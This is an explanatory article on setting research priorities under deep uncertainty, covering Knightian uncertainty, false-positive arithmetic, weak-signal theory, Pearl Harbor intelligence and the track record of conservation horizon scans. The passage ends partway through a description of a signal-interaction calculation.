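# Choosing research targets under deep uncertainty: weak signals, false positives and the limits of foresight

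## What is deep uncertainty, and why does it make research priorities hard to set?

Deep uncertainty exists when decision-makers do not know, or do not agree on, how a system works, how probable the outcomes are, or how good or bad those outcomes would be. Researchers and their funders are often in this position when they decide what to study next. A newly noticed chemical in river water, an odd cluster of infections, a quiet border dispute or a laboratory technique with no obvious use may matter a great deal in twenty years, but most such candidates will not. Nobody can study them all, and the evidence that would show which ones matter tends to arrive after funders have spent the money.

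A *candidate* is any possibility being considered as a research target. Several fields have studied parts of the problem of choosing among candidates. Foresight practitioners look for early signs of change, signal detection theory describes the errors that any detector makes, decision theorists ask how to choose without reliable probabilities, and scholars of science funding study what grant panels actually do. The underlying idea, that some uncertainty cannot be measured, came from economics about a century ago.

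### Risk and uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight sorted probabilities by where they come from in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), to explain why businesses make profits at all. A gambler can calculate the chance of a six from the symmetry of the die, without throwing it. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting how many similar houses burned in past years. A manufacturer considering enlarging his factory can do neither, because there are too few cases enough like his own to count. He makes an estimate, then estimates how far to trust it.

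On this account, a probability is useful because it describes a group of similar cases. A champagne producer cannot tell which bottles will burst, but the share that do is roughly constant, so the loss can be treated as a regular expense, like labour and materials. Later in the book, Knight gave the two situations the names still used today. "Risk" applies where the spread of outcomes over a group of cases is known from calculation or past experience, and "uncertainty" where it is not, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group.

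Most research candidates look more like Knight's factory expansion, which has no close precedents, than his champagne bottles, which burst at a known rate. But Knight did not think the line between the two was sharp, because people can always group a case with others if they define similarity loosely enough. He also thought that even true uncertainties show some regularity across many cases. A funder who can't estimate one candidate's chances may therefore still be able to estimate roughly how many of several hundred will succeed.

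A standard objection is that the distinction should make no difference to a rational person. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty*, a paper on how brains respond to uncertain rewards, contrasts a roulette wheel, where the odds are known, with the weather at a distant holiday destination, where the evidence is meagre or conflicting. In standard expected utility theory, which weighs the value of each outcome by its probability, the traveller should assign probabilities to the weather and decide as they would at roulette, because otherwise their choices will contradict one another. Knight conceded much of this, writing that someone who has to decide an isolated case expresses the estimate as a fraction and feels towards it as towards any other probability.

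The objection seems right but incomplete. A funder who ranks candidates behaves as if some are more likely to matter than others, even if nobody writes down the probabilities. But the theory doesn't supply those probabilities. One competent reviewer can give a candidate a one in ten chance of mattering while another gives it one in ten thousand, and neither may be able to show that the other is wrong.

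### What makes uncertainty deep

The phrase "deep uncertainty" owes much of its present use to RAND, an American policy research organisation. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, were looking for ways to analyse policies whose effects run for decades. They called uncertainty deep where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of these:

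- the model, meaning the account of what drives what;
- the probabilities to attach to the quantities in that model;
- the value to place on the different outcomes.

An ordinary family decision can involve all of them. Suppose an elderly woman has fallen twice at home and her children are discussing whether she should move. One thinks her tablets make her dizzy and another blames the stairs, so they lack a shared model. Even if they agreed that the stairs were to blame, they would not know how likely she is to fall again this winter. And if a doctor could tell them the probability, they might still disagree about whether her safety matters more than her independence.

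Any one of the three is enough to make uncertainty deep. RAND's current web page, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, still defines the term by the same parts in nearly the same words, and recommends policies that hold up across many plausible futures instead of the best policy for a single forecast. This definition is broader than Knight's in two ways. It includes disputes about mechanisms and values, whereas Knight was concerned with probability, and it counts disagreement between people as well as one person's ignorance.

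Research projects are usually ranked by multiplying three quantities: how likely the problem is to be real, how much it would matter if it were, and how much a study would help. Deep uncertainty makes all three hard to estimate. The first can't be estimated without probabilities. People with different values disagree about the second, since a decline in wild bees may be serious to a conservationist and minor to a grower who rents hives. The third can't be estimated without an agreed model, because nobody can say what a study ought to measure.

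*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which underlies the European Food Safety Authority's advice to its own scientists, gives two reasons why assessors may be unable to quantify an uncertainty. Sometimes they cannot judge its size. At other times the question is ill-defined, and more expertise won't help. "Will this candidate matter?" is ill-defined until someone specifies to whom, by when and how much. Some of what passes for deep uncertainty in priority-setting is probably loose wording, which is easy to fix.

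In *Tough enough?*, a paper on decision rules for long-term policy, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) found that specialists in deep uncertainty do not agree on how to classify levels of uncertainty. One influential scale they describe starts just below certainty, with cases that statistics can handle. Below those are cases where people can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, then cases where people know they lack a sound basis even for such a list, and at the bottom cases where people do not know that they are ignorant. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level near the top for cases where the evidence supports a range of probabilities, say between 1 and 20 per cent, but no single figure.

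*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that when uncertainty is deep, expert advice in the form of predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. A research agenda built on one confident forecast carries the same risk.

### Sparse, discontinuous and absent evidence

The ladder measures how much people know. Someone choosing research targets also needs to know why they know so little, because evidence can be missing for different reasons, and each requires different reasoning.

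Evidence is sparse when there are only a few observations but the process that produces them hasn't changed. For example, a hospital may have seen only three patients with an unusual lung infection. The sensible, standard responses are to give estimates with a wide range, use data from similar diseases, and collect more cases. Each new patient narrows the range a little.

Evidence is discontinuous when the past is no longer a guide to the future, however long the record. Most forecasts of passenger traffic through the Channel Tunnel, which opened in 1994, left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts ferry operators would make in response. Twenty years later, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than predicted. A longer series of ferry bookings from the 1970s and 1980s would not have corrected this mistake, and might have made it worse by narrowing the range around the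 wrong figure. Knight had already noted that confidence that past proportions will hold in future depends on a further judgement, which the statistics do not contain. Lempert and colleagues make a similar point about the long term, when forces quite unlike today's may dominate. The useful question in such cases is which parts of the old system survived the break.

When there is no evidence, researchers have nothing to average or extrapolate. What they can reasonably conclude depends on why the evidence is missing. People may have looked carefully and found nothing, nobody may have looked, or nobody may have thought of the possibility yet, which philosophers and economists call unawareness. *Back to WHAT?*, a paper on research ethics during the Covid-19 pandemic, calls something close to this "ignorance". People in that state know only some of the possible outcomes and none of their probabilities,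 whereas under "strict uncertainty" they know the possible outcomes and lack only the probabilities.

Real cases mix these conditions. In the first weeks of 2020, doctors had sparse data on how often Covid-19 killed, a record of earlier coronaviruses that might not apply, and no evidence about the disease's effects after a year. Funders who pay for research to reduce uncertainty should also expect it to increase uncertainty at times. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* reports the science-policy scholar Andy Stirling's view that further knowledge often unsettles what people thought they knew.

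### Four outcomes of a choice

Whatever the state of the evidence, researchers can pursue a candidate research target or pass it over, and it can prove important or not, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Important | Unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| Pursued | Hit | False positive |
| Passed over | Miss (false negative) | Correct rejection |

A *false positive* is a candidate that researchers pursue and that turns out not to matter. A *miss* is one that they pass over and that turns out to matter. Four proportions describe a search as a whole, and much confusion comes from swapping one for another:

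- The *base rate* is the share of all candidates that really matter.
- The *hit rate* is the share of the important candidates that the search picks out.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of the unimportant candidates that the search picks out.
- *Precision* is the share of the picked candidates that really matter.

The false-positive rate and precision sound like two descriptions of the same thing. They are fractions of different groups. A search with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent wrongly picks one in twenty of the unimportant candidates, and this says nothing yet about what share of its picks are wrong. That depends on how many unimportant candidates there were to begin with. Writing *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-positive rate:

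precision = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Each row of the table describes an invented search of 10,000 candidates with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Only the base rate changes. Few real searches of uncertain futures are likely to be this accurate.

| Base rate | Important candidates | Hits | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
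| 2% | 200 | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 16 | 499 | 3% |

The search has the same hit rate and false-positive rate in every row. In the top row, four in five of its picks are right. In the middle row three in four are wrong, and in the bottom row nearly all are, because bad targets are so much more common than good ones that even the small share picked by mistake outnumbers the good ones found. For half its picks to be right at a base rate of 2 per cent, the search would need a false-positive rate of about 1.6 per cent, with no loss of hits.

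A list of candidates can be worth having even if most of them turn out not to matter. In the middle row, a picked candidate is about twelve times as likely to matter as one drawn at random. So the failure of most of a funder's early bets does not by itself show that the funder chose badly, since important candidates may just be rare.

But the arithmetic needs a base rate, and under deep uncertainty nobody has a firm one. Funders see what became of the projects they funded but seldom follow up the ones they rejected, so the misses remain unknown. Without them, nobody can work out the hit rate or the base rate. It is also uncertain which column a candidate belongs in, because people with different values will sort it differently, and one that seems unimportant after ten years may seem important after thirty. The table also leaves out any possibility that nobody has thought of.

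### Studying a possibility and acting on it

"Pursued" can mean that a funder pays someone to study a possibility, or that a government acts on it by regulating a product, building a sea wall or evacuating a town. How much the errors in the table matter depends heavily on which meaning applies, and people who disagree about false alarms sometimes have different meanings in mind.

Suppose a pilot study costs £50,000. At a precision of 25 per cent, a funder pays for about four studies for each important candidate it finds, or roughly £200,000. Many funders would consider that a bargain. Now suppose the same search, with the same error rates, leads to an evacuation for each candidate it picks. Three in four evacuations are then unnecessary. The people evacuated have no part in the choice, cannot recover the weeks they lose, and may be less willing to leave next time.

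Arguments for precaution apply mainly to decisions about how to act. *The Idea of Precaution*, on the regulation of new biotechnologies, examines the thesis that people have a duty to prevent possible damage, or to keep it within permissible limits, even when they know only that its probability is above zero. This thesis gives little help in choosing what to study, since nearly every candidate on a long list has a probability above zero. It would also be demanding to follow as a rule for action, and at low base rates most of the measures it required would guard against harms that would not have occurred anyway.

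Studying candidates before acting on them can also reduce wasted effort. If the 650 picks in the middle row go through a second check with the same error rates, about 128 of the 160 important candidates pass, along with about 25 of the 490 unimportant ones. Precision rises from 25 to 84 per cent. This assumes that the two checks err independently, which is optimistic if the same experts with the same blind spots carry out both. The second check also discards 32 important candidates, so the two stages together find 64 per cent of the important ones, compared with 80 per cent for the first check alone.

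Study has other drawbacks too. Money and skilled people used on one candidate are not available for the next, and an official who would rather not act can always ask for another report. Time matters most when the harm moves quickly. If a flood is two days off and the survey takes a month, choosing to study is in effect choosing not to act, and the authorities should judge that choice by the harm a miss would do.

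## What is a weak signal?

A weak signal is an early, ambiguous sign of a change whose nature and importance are not yet clear. The idea comes from business strategy, where the management scholar Igor Ansoff used it in the 1970s to explain why large companies with elaborate planning departments kept facing events they had not prepared for.

Ansoff wrote *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975) after the oil crisis. In October 1973 Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States and several other countries, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. Similar surprises had hit individual firms since the early 1950s, and the usual explanation was that those firms lacked modern forecasting and planning systems. But most of the firms caught by the oil crisis had such systems. The embargo surprised even experts who had expected oil prices to rise, according to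 *Straws That Tell the Wind* (van Veen, 2020), a thesis on how top managers notice change.

Ansoff thought managers tended to ignore vague information until it was precise enough to go into a plan, when there was often little they could do about it. Annual planning made this worse, because new information seldom interrupted a cycle once it had started. He proposed that managers instead take whatever they knew, however little, and ask which decisions it already supported. In *Strategic issue management*, Ansoff (1980) developed this into a system for responding to signals as they arrive, and proposed criteria for choosing between this system and periodic planning.

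### From a sense of threat to a calculable outcome

Ansoff distinguished five states of knowledge about a threat or an opportunity. The German management scholar Ulli Arnold lists them in an early critique, *Strategische Unternehmensführung und das Konzept der "Schwachen Signale"* (1981). The illustration in the right-hand column below is invented.

| | What managers know | A car maker and oil, around 1972 |
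|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something is developing | Fuel supplies feel less secure |
| 2 | Where it is coming from | The Arab oil producers |
| 3 | What form it will take | An embargo, with cuts in output |
| 4 | How they could respond | Build smaller cars, hold fewer large ones in stock |
| 5 | What the consequences would be | Sales lost with and without each response |

He matched these states with graduated responses. When information is vaguest, managers can only raise their awareness, by monitoring their surroundings and working out which parts of the firm a shock would hurt. When they know more, they can build flexibility, for instance by buying machinery that can switch between large and small cars. Direct action, such as closing a factory, needs more precise knowledge. Each of the three can apply to the firm's dealings with the outside world or to its own organisation, which makes six responses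 in all. The early ones are usually cheap and easy to reverse, so a firm loses little by using them on a false alarm.

Arnold thought part of Ansoff's scheme was circular. Ansoff wanted to make vague information useful for action, but for the vaguest information, the action he recommended was to gather more. That complaint is fair from a manufacturer but has less force for a research funder, because gathering information is what a funder pays for, and deciding to investigate something commits part of its budget.

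The order of the states is a bigger problem, because it suggests that a signal moves from one to the next. *Contextualising weak signals* (Ahlqvist and Uotila, 2020) criticises the wider theory for assuming that an issue grows in a straight line from embryo to full trend. Many vague worries are never traced to a source, and others take a definite form and then fade. Arnold also noted that Ansoff gave no way to predict the time between the signal and the event, although the choice between waiting and acting depends on it.

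### Surveillance, mentality and power

An organisation that wants early warnings may still miss them, because information about an event must pass through three filters before it can affect a decision. Ansoff described these filters in 1984, and *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* (Ilmola and Kuusi, 2006) explains how each one works.

- The *surveillance filter* consists of the methods an organisation uses to collect information. If the car maker tracks only sales and steel prices, it will have no record of a speech by an oil minister.
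- The *mentality filter* consists of managers' beliefs about how their world works. Managers who are sure that petrol will stay cheap may hear about the speech and take it for bluster.
- The *power filter* consists of resistance from people who would lose standing if the information were true. The head of the large-car division might ask for one more market survey.

Fixing one filter may leave the others in place. Collecting more data won't change what managers believe, and convincing an analyst won't help if the analyst's superior has a reason to delay.

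The same thing happens in research. Ilmola and Kuusi describe how a new technology often begins with a few enthusiasts who struggle to get funding because the people who control it do not share their beliefs. Some carry on without their managers' full knowledge. If the idea looks promising, the rest of the field may follow quickly. Stories like this are a good argument for tolerating unofficial projects, but they mostly come from projects that worked, because failed ones are rarely written up.

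Every organisation has to filter signals because it cannot examine everything. Ilmola and Kuusi distinguish a filter's width, the variety of signals it lets through, from its depth, how thoroughly people analyse each one. A wider filter also lets in more irrelevant signals. They proposed that open questions widen a filter, while group discussion makes it deeper but narrower because participants settle on a shared interpretation. After a study inside a global energy company, they concluded that the aims and method of a search strongly affect its results.

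Van Veen's work bears on the mentality filter. She treats weakness as the distance between new information and what the person receiving it already knows, so the same report can be weak for one manager and strong for another. In an experiment, twenty top managers interpreted ambiguous material while thinking aloud, which produced 208 observations. They interpreted weaker signals less, apparently because they had little knowledge to connect them to, whereas earlier writing had suggested that weaker signals would need more interpretation. The sample was small, but the result suggests that reviewers who say little about a proposal may find it unfamiliar rather than unimportant.

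### Signal, issue and interpretation

People often use "weak signal" both for a piece of evidence and for the change it might point to. The Finnish futures researcher Elina Hiltunen separated the two by adapting a theory of signs from the American philosopher Charles Peirce. *The Signification Process of the Future Sign* (Kuusi and Hiltunen, 2007) illustrates her division with a road sign. The *signal* is the painted piece of metal that a driver can see. The *issue* is the dangerous bend it refers to. The *interpretation* is what the driver takes the sign to mean.

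Each of these can change without the others. In another of their examples, a meteor approaching the earth first appears as a small spot of light, which grows as the meteor comes closer, whatever anyone believes about it. Observers then write newspaper articles, which are secondary signals because they reflect somebody's interpretation. Secondary signals can multiply while the issue stays the same, which Kuusi and Hiltunen call hype. People can also suppress them while the issue grows.

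Counting mentions, as some scanning software does, can overstate the strength of a signal, because forty articles about one laboratory result still describe only one result. Before treating a signal as stronger than it was last year, a funder should check whether there are new observations or only new reports of the old ones.

The road sign also shows why it is hard to judge warnings afterwards. Drivers who see it slow down, so the bend becomes less dangerous. If a warning leads people to prevent the harm, the candidate may later look like a false positive, even though the warning was correct.

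### Conflicting definitions and hindsight

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of a weak signal. In *Weak signals*, Holopainen and Toivonen argue that the concept originally lacked an accurate definition. In *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, van Veen and Ortt (2021) describe how strategic planning, foresight and the study of entrepreneurs each developed their own terms. There are now dozens of definitions, some of them incompatible.

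The French futurist Michel Godet defines a weak signal as a factor of change that people can hardly perceive now but that will become a strong trend, and Ilmola and Kuusi adopt his definition. It rules out false positives, because anything that fails to become a trend was never a weak signal, and nobody can apply it until the outcome is known. *Weak signals from the future* (2025), a guide from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, follows Hiltunen (2010) in defining a weak signal as something that has already happened, that strikes the observer as strange or even ridiculous, and that could be a sign of a bigger change. This definition can be applied before the outcome is known, and it allows for signals that turn out to mean nothing.

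However weak signals are defined, they may be visible only in hindsight. Arnold raised this suspicion in 1981, when he noticed that Ansoff had illustrated his responses with historical examples. He suggested that weak signals may be the information people can pick out once they know what happened, in which case a system built on them would give late warnings instead of early ones.

The American mortgage crisis shows why this objection is serious. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Make Sense of Weak Signals* lists people who saw trouble coming. Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in 2001 about lenders luring people with poor credit into mortgages they could not afford. The investor Warren Buffett attacked complex derivatives in 2002. The hedge-fund manager John Paulson made $15 billion in 2007 by betting against risky mortgages. These cases show that warnings existed and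 that at least one person profited from acting on them, but not how a banker in 2002 could have told the good warnings from the bad ones. For that we would need a list of all the financial warnings people gave that year, including the ones that came to nothing.

This objection applies to lists that people compile after the event. If people record signals, with their dates and possible meanings, before the outcomes are known, others can later check how often those interpretations were right.

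### Pearl Harbor

The best-known account of missed signals concerns Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why the attack surprised the United States, which had so much intelligence about Japan. American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. In September Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into areas and report which ships lay in each. At the start of December the Japanese navy changed its radio call signs, only a month after the previous change, and American listeners lost track of its aircraft carriers. In the same week Tokyo ordered several embassies and consulates to destroy their codes.

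Officials at the time saw these facts among many others, so the attack was harder to foresee than it seems when the facts are placed side by side. Japanese agents were also reporting on ships in other ports. The carriers had gone silent before, while they were in home waters. A good deal of intelligence correctly pointed to a Japanese advance in South-East Asia. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had enough relevant information but failed to pick it out from a mass of irrelevant material, which she called noise.

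Silberzahn and Jones, who write about strategic surprise, question the common explanation that surprises come from a failure to separate signals from noise. They note that monitoring weak signals has become a staple of competitive intelligence, helped by software that processes huge amounts of data, but they think people are missing a hypothesis. A request for a map of ships at anchor is a signal of an air raid only to someone who is already wondering about one.

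Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, officers in Hawaii received warnings and misinterpreted them. After Washington sent a war warning on 27 November, the army's commander there prepared for sabotage. His men parked their aircraft close together, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, a radar station detected the Japanese planes while they were still far out at sea. There was little wrong with the signal, but the officer who took the report was expecting American bombers from California. He assumed the radar had detected those and told the operators not to worry.

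But two American air commanders in Hawaii had raised the hypothesis in March 1941, when they wrote that an attack by carrier aircraft was the most likely and dangerous threat to the island. Their report did not determine how other people read the evidence that autumn. The people who receive the evidence have to be considering a possibility themselves, even if someone else in their organisation has already thought of it.

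Probability theory can express both diagnoses. An observation *E* supports a hypothesis *H* if it is more likely when *H* is true than when *H* is false. The strength of the support is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(*E* given *H*) / P(*E* given not-*H*)

The new odds of *H* are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose an analyst in October 1941 put the chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor at 1 in 100. She thinks the request about the harbour would be 90 per cent likely if Japan were planning one, and 30 per cent likely if it were only keeping track of the fleet. The ratio is 3, so the chance rises to about 3 in 100. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could reasonably have read the message without alarm, even though it looks like a clear warning in hindsight.

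The order to destroy codes was strong evidence that war was coming but almost none about where, since Japan would have sent it whether it meant to strike Hawaii or only Malaya. Wohlstetter's noise consists of observations like this, whose likelihood ratio for the question at hand is close to 1. Silberzahn and Jones are concerned with an earlier problem, which is that an analyst who has never thought of an attack on Hawaii has no *H* to put into the formula.

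### Scanning with a question in mind

If an observation is a signal only relative to a hypothesis, telling people to "watch for weak signals" gives them very little guidance. Arnold likewise argued that people without some prior understanding of what might be coming will register only noise.

Research on *sensemaking*, a term associated with the organisational psychologist Karl Weick, suggests a partial reply. It studies how groups work out what an observation means by comparing it with what they already believe. People can notice that something is odd without having the right hypothesis in advance, as long as it violates an expectation they hold. *Module 3*, a training manual on scanning from the government foresight body Policy Horizons Canada, similarly describes weak signals as things that do not fit our understanding of the expected future. The thirteen experienced top managers van Veen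 interviewed advised looking for information far from what one already knows, using a wide range of sources, and putting off interpretation until several viewpoints were available.

This reply seems right about how people notice things, but surprise is a poor guide to importance. Odd things happen all the time, and an anomaly shows that some belief may be wrong without showing which one. People also cannot stay alert to everything indefinitely. Arnold compared them to a driver who concentrates hard for so long that his attention slips.

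The alternative is to give people explicit questions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Vigilant Companies Gain an Edge in Turbulent Times* gives the example of the chocolate business, which looks fairly stable from the outside. Its managers could still ask whether suppliers use child labour, how climate change will affect them, or how unrest in Turkey would affect the hazelnut supply. Each question works as a hypothesis and gives someone a place to look. A manager who has asked about hazelnuts will know why a small news item about a Turkish harvest matters.

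The drawback is that people tend to find what they ask about. If Ilmola and Kuusi are right that open questions widen a filter, a list of specific questions will narrow it, and the most surprising changes are the least likely to be on the list. A sensible funder would use both kinds of question, for example by giving most of its scanners specific questions, asking a few people from other fields to report what puzzles them, and turning the better puzzles into questions for the following year.

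### What a usable definition must include

A definition of a weak signal for choosing research targets must distinguish the evidence from the possibility it supports. That possibility is the candidate, which corresponds to Hiltunen's "issue", and a weak signal is an observation that bears on it. The definition must allow a signal to turn out to be a false positive. Because weakness depends on what the observer knows, the definition must also specify whose expectations the observation conflicts with.

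In practice, whoever records a weak signal should write down:

- what someone observed, where and when, traced back to the first report;
- what change it might indicate, by what date, in words that could prove wrong;
- the most ordinary explanation that would also account for it;
- who found it surprising, and who might not.

Suppose two sampling stations on a river detect a compound that the regional laboratory has never seen. The chemist who records it might write that it could come from a new industrial process, in which case it should appear in at least three other rivers within five years. She would add that a contaminated batch of sample bottles could produce the same reading. Under the last heading, she might note that the result surprised everyone in the laboratory, but that nobody has yet asked the dye works upstream, where staff may recognise the compound at once.

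## How are weak signals searched for, and how often do the finds prove right?

People search for weak signals either by asking experts or by running software over large collections of text. Expert searches are often *horizon scans*, which are organised searches for emerging issues that few people have recognised. One of the best-documented is an annual scan of issues that could affect wildlife conservation. Ten years after the first scan, its organisers judged that a third of the issues it listed had gone on to have widespread effects, while about a quarter had had little or no effect. Software searches are harder to judge, but in a test from September 2026, the best system found fewer than one in five of the early research topics it was asked to recover.

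### How the conservation scan works

William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge University, has led the annual horizon scan of conservation issues since 2009. Each year a panel lists 15 issues that most conservationists don't yet know much about but that could affect the world's wildlife within about ten years. The panel uses a version of the Delphi technique, in which people score ideas privately, discuss them, and then score them again. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes each step of the latest round.

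First, 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers consulted an estimated 700 other people between them, and each submitted two to five issues. The consultation helps to stop the list from reflecting only what those 26 people happen to read. It does not remove the bias towards rich countries, since the organisers claim only that more than 10 per cent of those consulted came from outside Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan.

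The organisers look for specific suggestions. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (The Applied Ecologist's Blog, 2019) gives the example of invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, and warns against general topics that many people have already heard of and that are difficult to respond to. Specific issues are also easier to check later, for example by looking for lionfish in the Atlantic.

The panel received 96 submissions for 2026. The organisers removed six about cuts and shifts in government funding, because these were already happening, and merged duplicates, which left 88. Each participant then gave every issue a single score from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. Scoring was confidential so that nobody could copy a famous colleague. *Horizon scanning* (Schindler and Guadarrama Baena, 2023), a guide for the European Environment Agency, lists the bandwagon effect, the tendency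 to adopt popular beliefs, among five biases that can distort a scan.

Reading 88 summaries is tiring, and people may score the last ones carelessly, so the organisers gave each participant the list in one of three orders, chosen at random. They also converted each person's scores into ranks, so that someone who used the whole scale from 1 to 1,000 would not have more influence than someone who scored everything between 400 and 600. They chose the final list by each issue's median rank, which a single enthusiast can barely change.

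The organisers next checked for familiarity. They treated an issue as too well known if more than 55 per cent of the participants had already heard of it, although participants could argue for keeping it. Without such a rule, panels tend to drift towards important but familiar problems. Three issues failed this check in 2026. The organisers also replaced one issue that raised ethical concerns and another that an earlier scan had covered.

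Thirty-five issues went forward to a workshop in September 2025. Before the workshop, each participant researched four or five issues that other people had submitted, so no issue depended on its proposer's account of the evidence. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, explain that organisers usually assign issues to people from outside the subject, who may have fewer preconceptions. Specialists still add what they know during the discussion. The issues also stay anonymous, which makes them easier to criticise without offending whoever suggested them.

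Participants scored each issue again right after discussing it. The organisers revealed the 15 winners only at the end of the workshop, which makes tactical voting harder. The final list for 2026 included the plastic cables that military drones leave behind, the drying of soils around the world, and the possibility that weight-loss drugs will reduce demand for beef and so for farmland.

Two submissions turned out to be AI-generated. The panel examined both more closely than the rest, and neither reached the final 15.

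The exercise is cheap. The Applied Ecologist's Blog put its annual budget at £9,000, or £600 for each issue on the list, though this almost certainly excludes the value of the experts' time.

The procedure sensibly starts with an open question put to many people and leaves group discussion until later, when there are fewer ideas for it to narrow. But the resulting list does not rank research targets by importance, because participants combine novelty and impact in one score. Two people can give an issue 600 for opposite reasons, and a serious problem that everyone knows about should score badly. The funding cuts show how much this can leave out. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) describes erosion of environmental data and pressure on conservation finance as shaping what happens to every issue on the list, yet neither qualified for it.

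### Ten years after the first list

In 2018 the organisers wrote a short review of each of the 15 issues from their first scan, counted how often scientific papers and news articles had mentioned it before and after 2009, and scored how much its importance had changed. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reports that five issues had widespread prominence and effects, six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

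The five successes included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones and similar devices to collect environmental data. Some were obscure when the panel chose them, so it was not just repeating what the profession already believed. When the organisers surveyed conservation organisations in 2010, about three-quarters had not heard of microplastic pollution and about half had not heard of synthetic meat.

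The list's precision depends on how large an issue's effects must be for it to count as important. Five of the 15 issues had widespread effects, a precision of 33 per cent. Including those with moderate effects brings the total to 11, or 73 per cent. Because the list is short, these figures are also uncertain. If the issues are treated as independent draws, a 95 per cent confidence interval around the stricter figure runs from about 12 to 62 per cent. A funder can reasonably conclude that a list like this contains some important issues, but not what share of next year's list will be important.

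These figures may also be too generous. Sutherland led both the scan and the review, and people who have run a project for ten years may tend to see moderate effects where an outsider would see low ones. Article counts may also reflect hype, some of it perhaps created by the scan itself. The review would be more convincing if assessors had scored the panel's issues mixed in with others, without knowing which ones the panel had chosen.

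The biggest gap is that nobody followed up the issues the panel rejected. Without that follow-up, it is impossible to calculate the hit rate or tell how much the panel's judgement contributed.

Readers can't tell from the published list alone how well a scan's panel chose its issues. A panel might list 15 issues and reject 70, and ten years later 11 of the listed issues might have mattered. If 10 of the rejected issues have mattered too, the panel found about half of the important issues, and its picks were about five times as likely to matter as its rejects. But if 51 of the rejected issues have mattered, the panel could have done equally well by choosing at random.

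It would not be difficult to find out, because the organisers already have a score for every submission. They could seal the full list and ask outsiders to assess all of it after ten years. In another exercise, Antarctic researchers submitted about 1,000 scientific questions, and 75 representatives reduced them to 80. As Wintle and colleagues note, the organisers published all 1,000, so anyone can check what became of the rejected questions. Even a complete follow-up would miss issues that nobody submitted.

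### Later reviews and averted harms

The conservation scan's organisers have continued to look back, but less systematically. Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues say in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025* that many of the issues from ten years earlier grew in importance. The 2026 paper discusses six issues from the 2016 scan, none of which seems a clear failure. This is weak evidence about the scan's accuracy, because the organisers chose which issues to discuss and do not say what happened to the others.

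One of the six was "artificial superintelligence". Sutherland and colleagues cite the use of artificial intelligence to identify species, process images and sound recordings, and make maps as evidence that this issue developed rapidly. The 2016 panel deserves some credit for drawing conservationists' attention to AI. But none of these uses is superintelligence, and counting them as confirmation is a loose test. Someone should have written down in 2016 what would count as evidence that the issue had arrived.

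In 2016 the panel warned that melting sea ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to fishing fleets. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 banned unregulated fishing there for at least 16 years. The issue looks like a false positive if it is judged by its effects on fish, but the agreement may have averted a real danger. Sutherland and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether listing an issue affects what happens to it.

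Mongabay concludes that a scan's accuracy matters less than whether it improves preparedness. This seems to be why people run scans, but it makes scans harder to evaluate. If an issue grows, the organisers can say they gave early warning, and if it fades, they can say people were prepared. A test of preparedness would have to compare organisations that changed their plans because of a scan with similar organisations that had not read it.

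Naming a good target also does not guarantee that anyone will study it. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* revisits a list of research questions, an exercise related to horizon scanning. It uses a questionnaire and a literature review to compare each question's relevance with the attention it had received, measured by the number of review articles about it. Some highly relevant questions, many of them about freshwater ecosystems, had attracted few reviews in ten years.

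### A survey of 790 people

The United Nations Environment Programme and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, ran a much larger search in 2023 and 2024. Researchers published an analysis of it in 2026. The organisers invited 6,000 people to a Delphi survey, and 790 people from 132 countries took part. Each could describe up to three early signs of change in their own words, and together they submitted 1,200 entries.

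Three teams of analysts sorted the entries into 29 groups. The organisers then asked 42 specialists to test the groups against four scenarios for 2050, and ended up with 280 candidate signals. In a second round, 512 of the original respondents rated each signal for likelihood, impact and timing. A signal reached the shortlist if it was in the top quarter for impact and the top half for likelihood. The organisers also admitted signals that at least five respondents had flagged as wild cards, because a rule based on likelihood would exclude rare disasters. A panel of experts then chose 20, aiming to balance subjects and regions.

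Some of the 20 are not weak signals in the sense of being early or little known. They include antibiotic resistance, which the World Health Organization had already named among the ten biggest threats to global health, and rising fossil-fuel subsidies, which the researchers rated low in novelty. The conservation scan's familiarity rule would probably have removed both.

In the last stage, 24 members of the panel judged how the signals affect each other. They considered every ordered pair, 380 in all, and asked what would happen to the second signal if the first grew stronger. The scores ran from −3, for strongly restricting it, to +3, for strongly promoting it. The researchers then included indirect effects. If *M* is the 20-by-20 table of scores, they calculated:

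combined influence = *M* + *M*²

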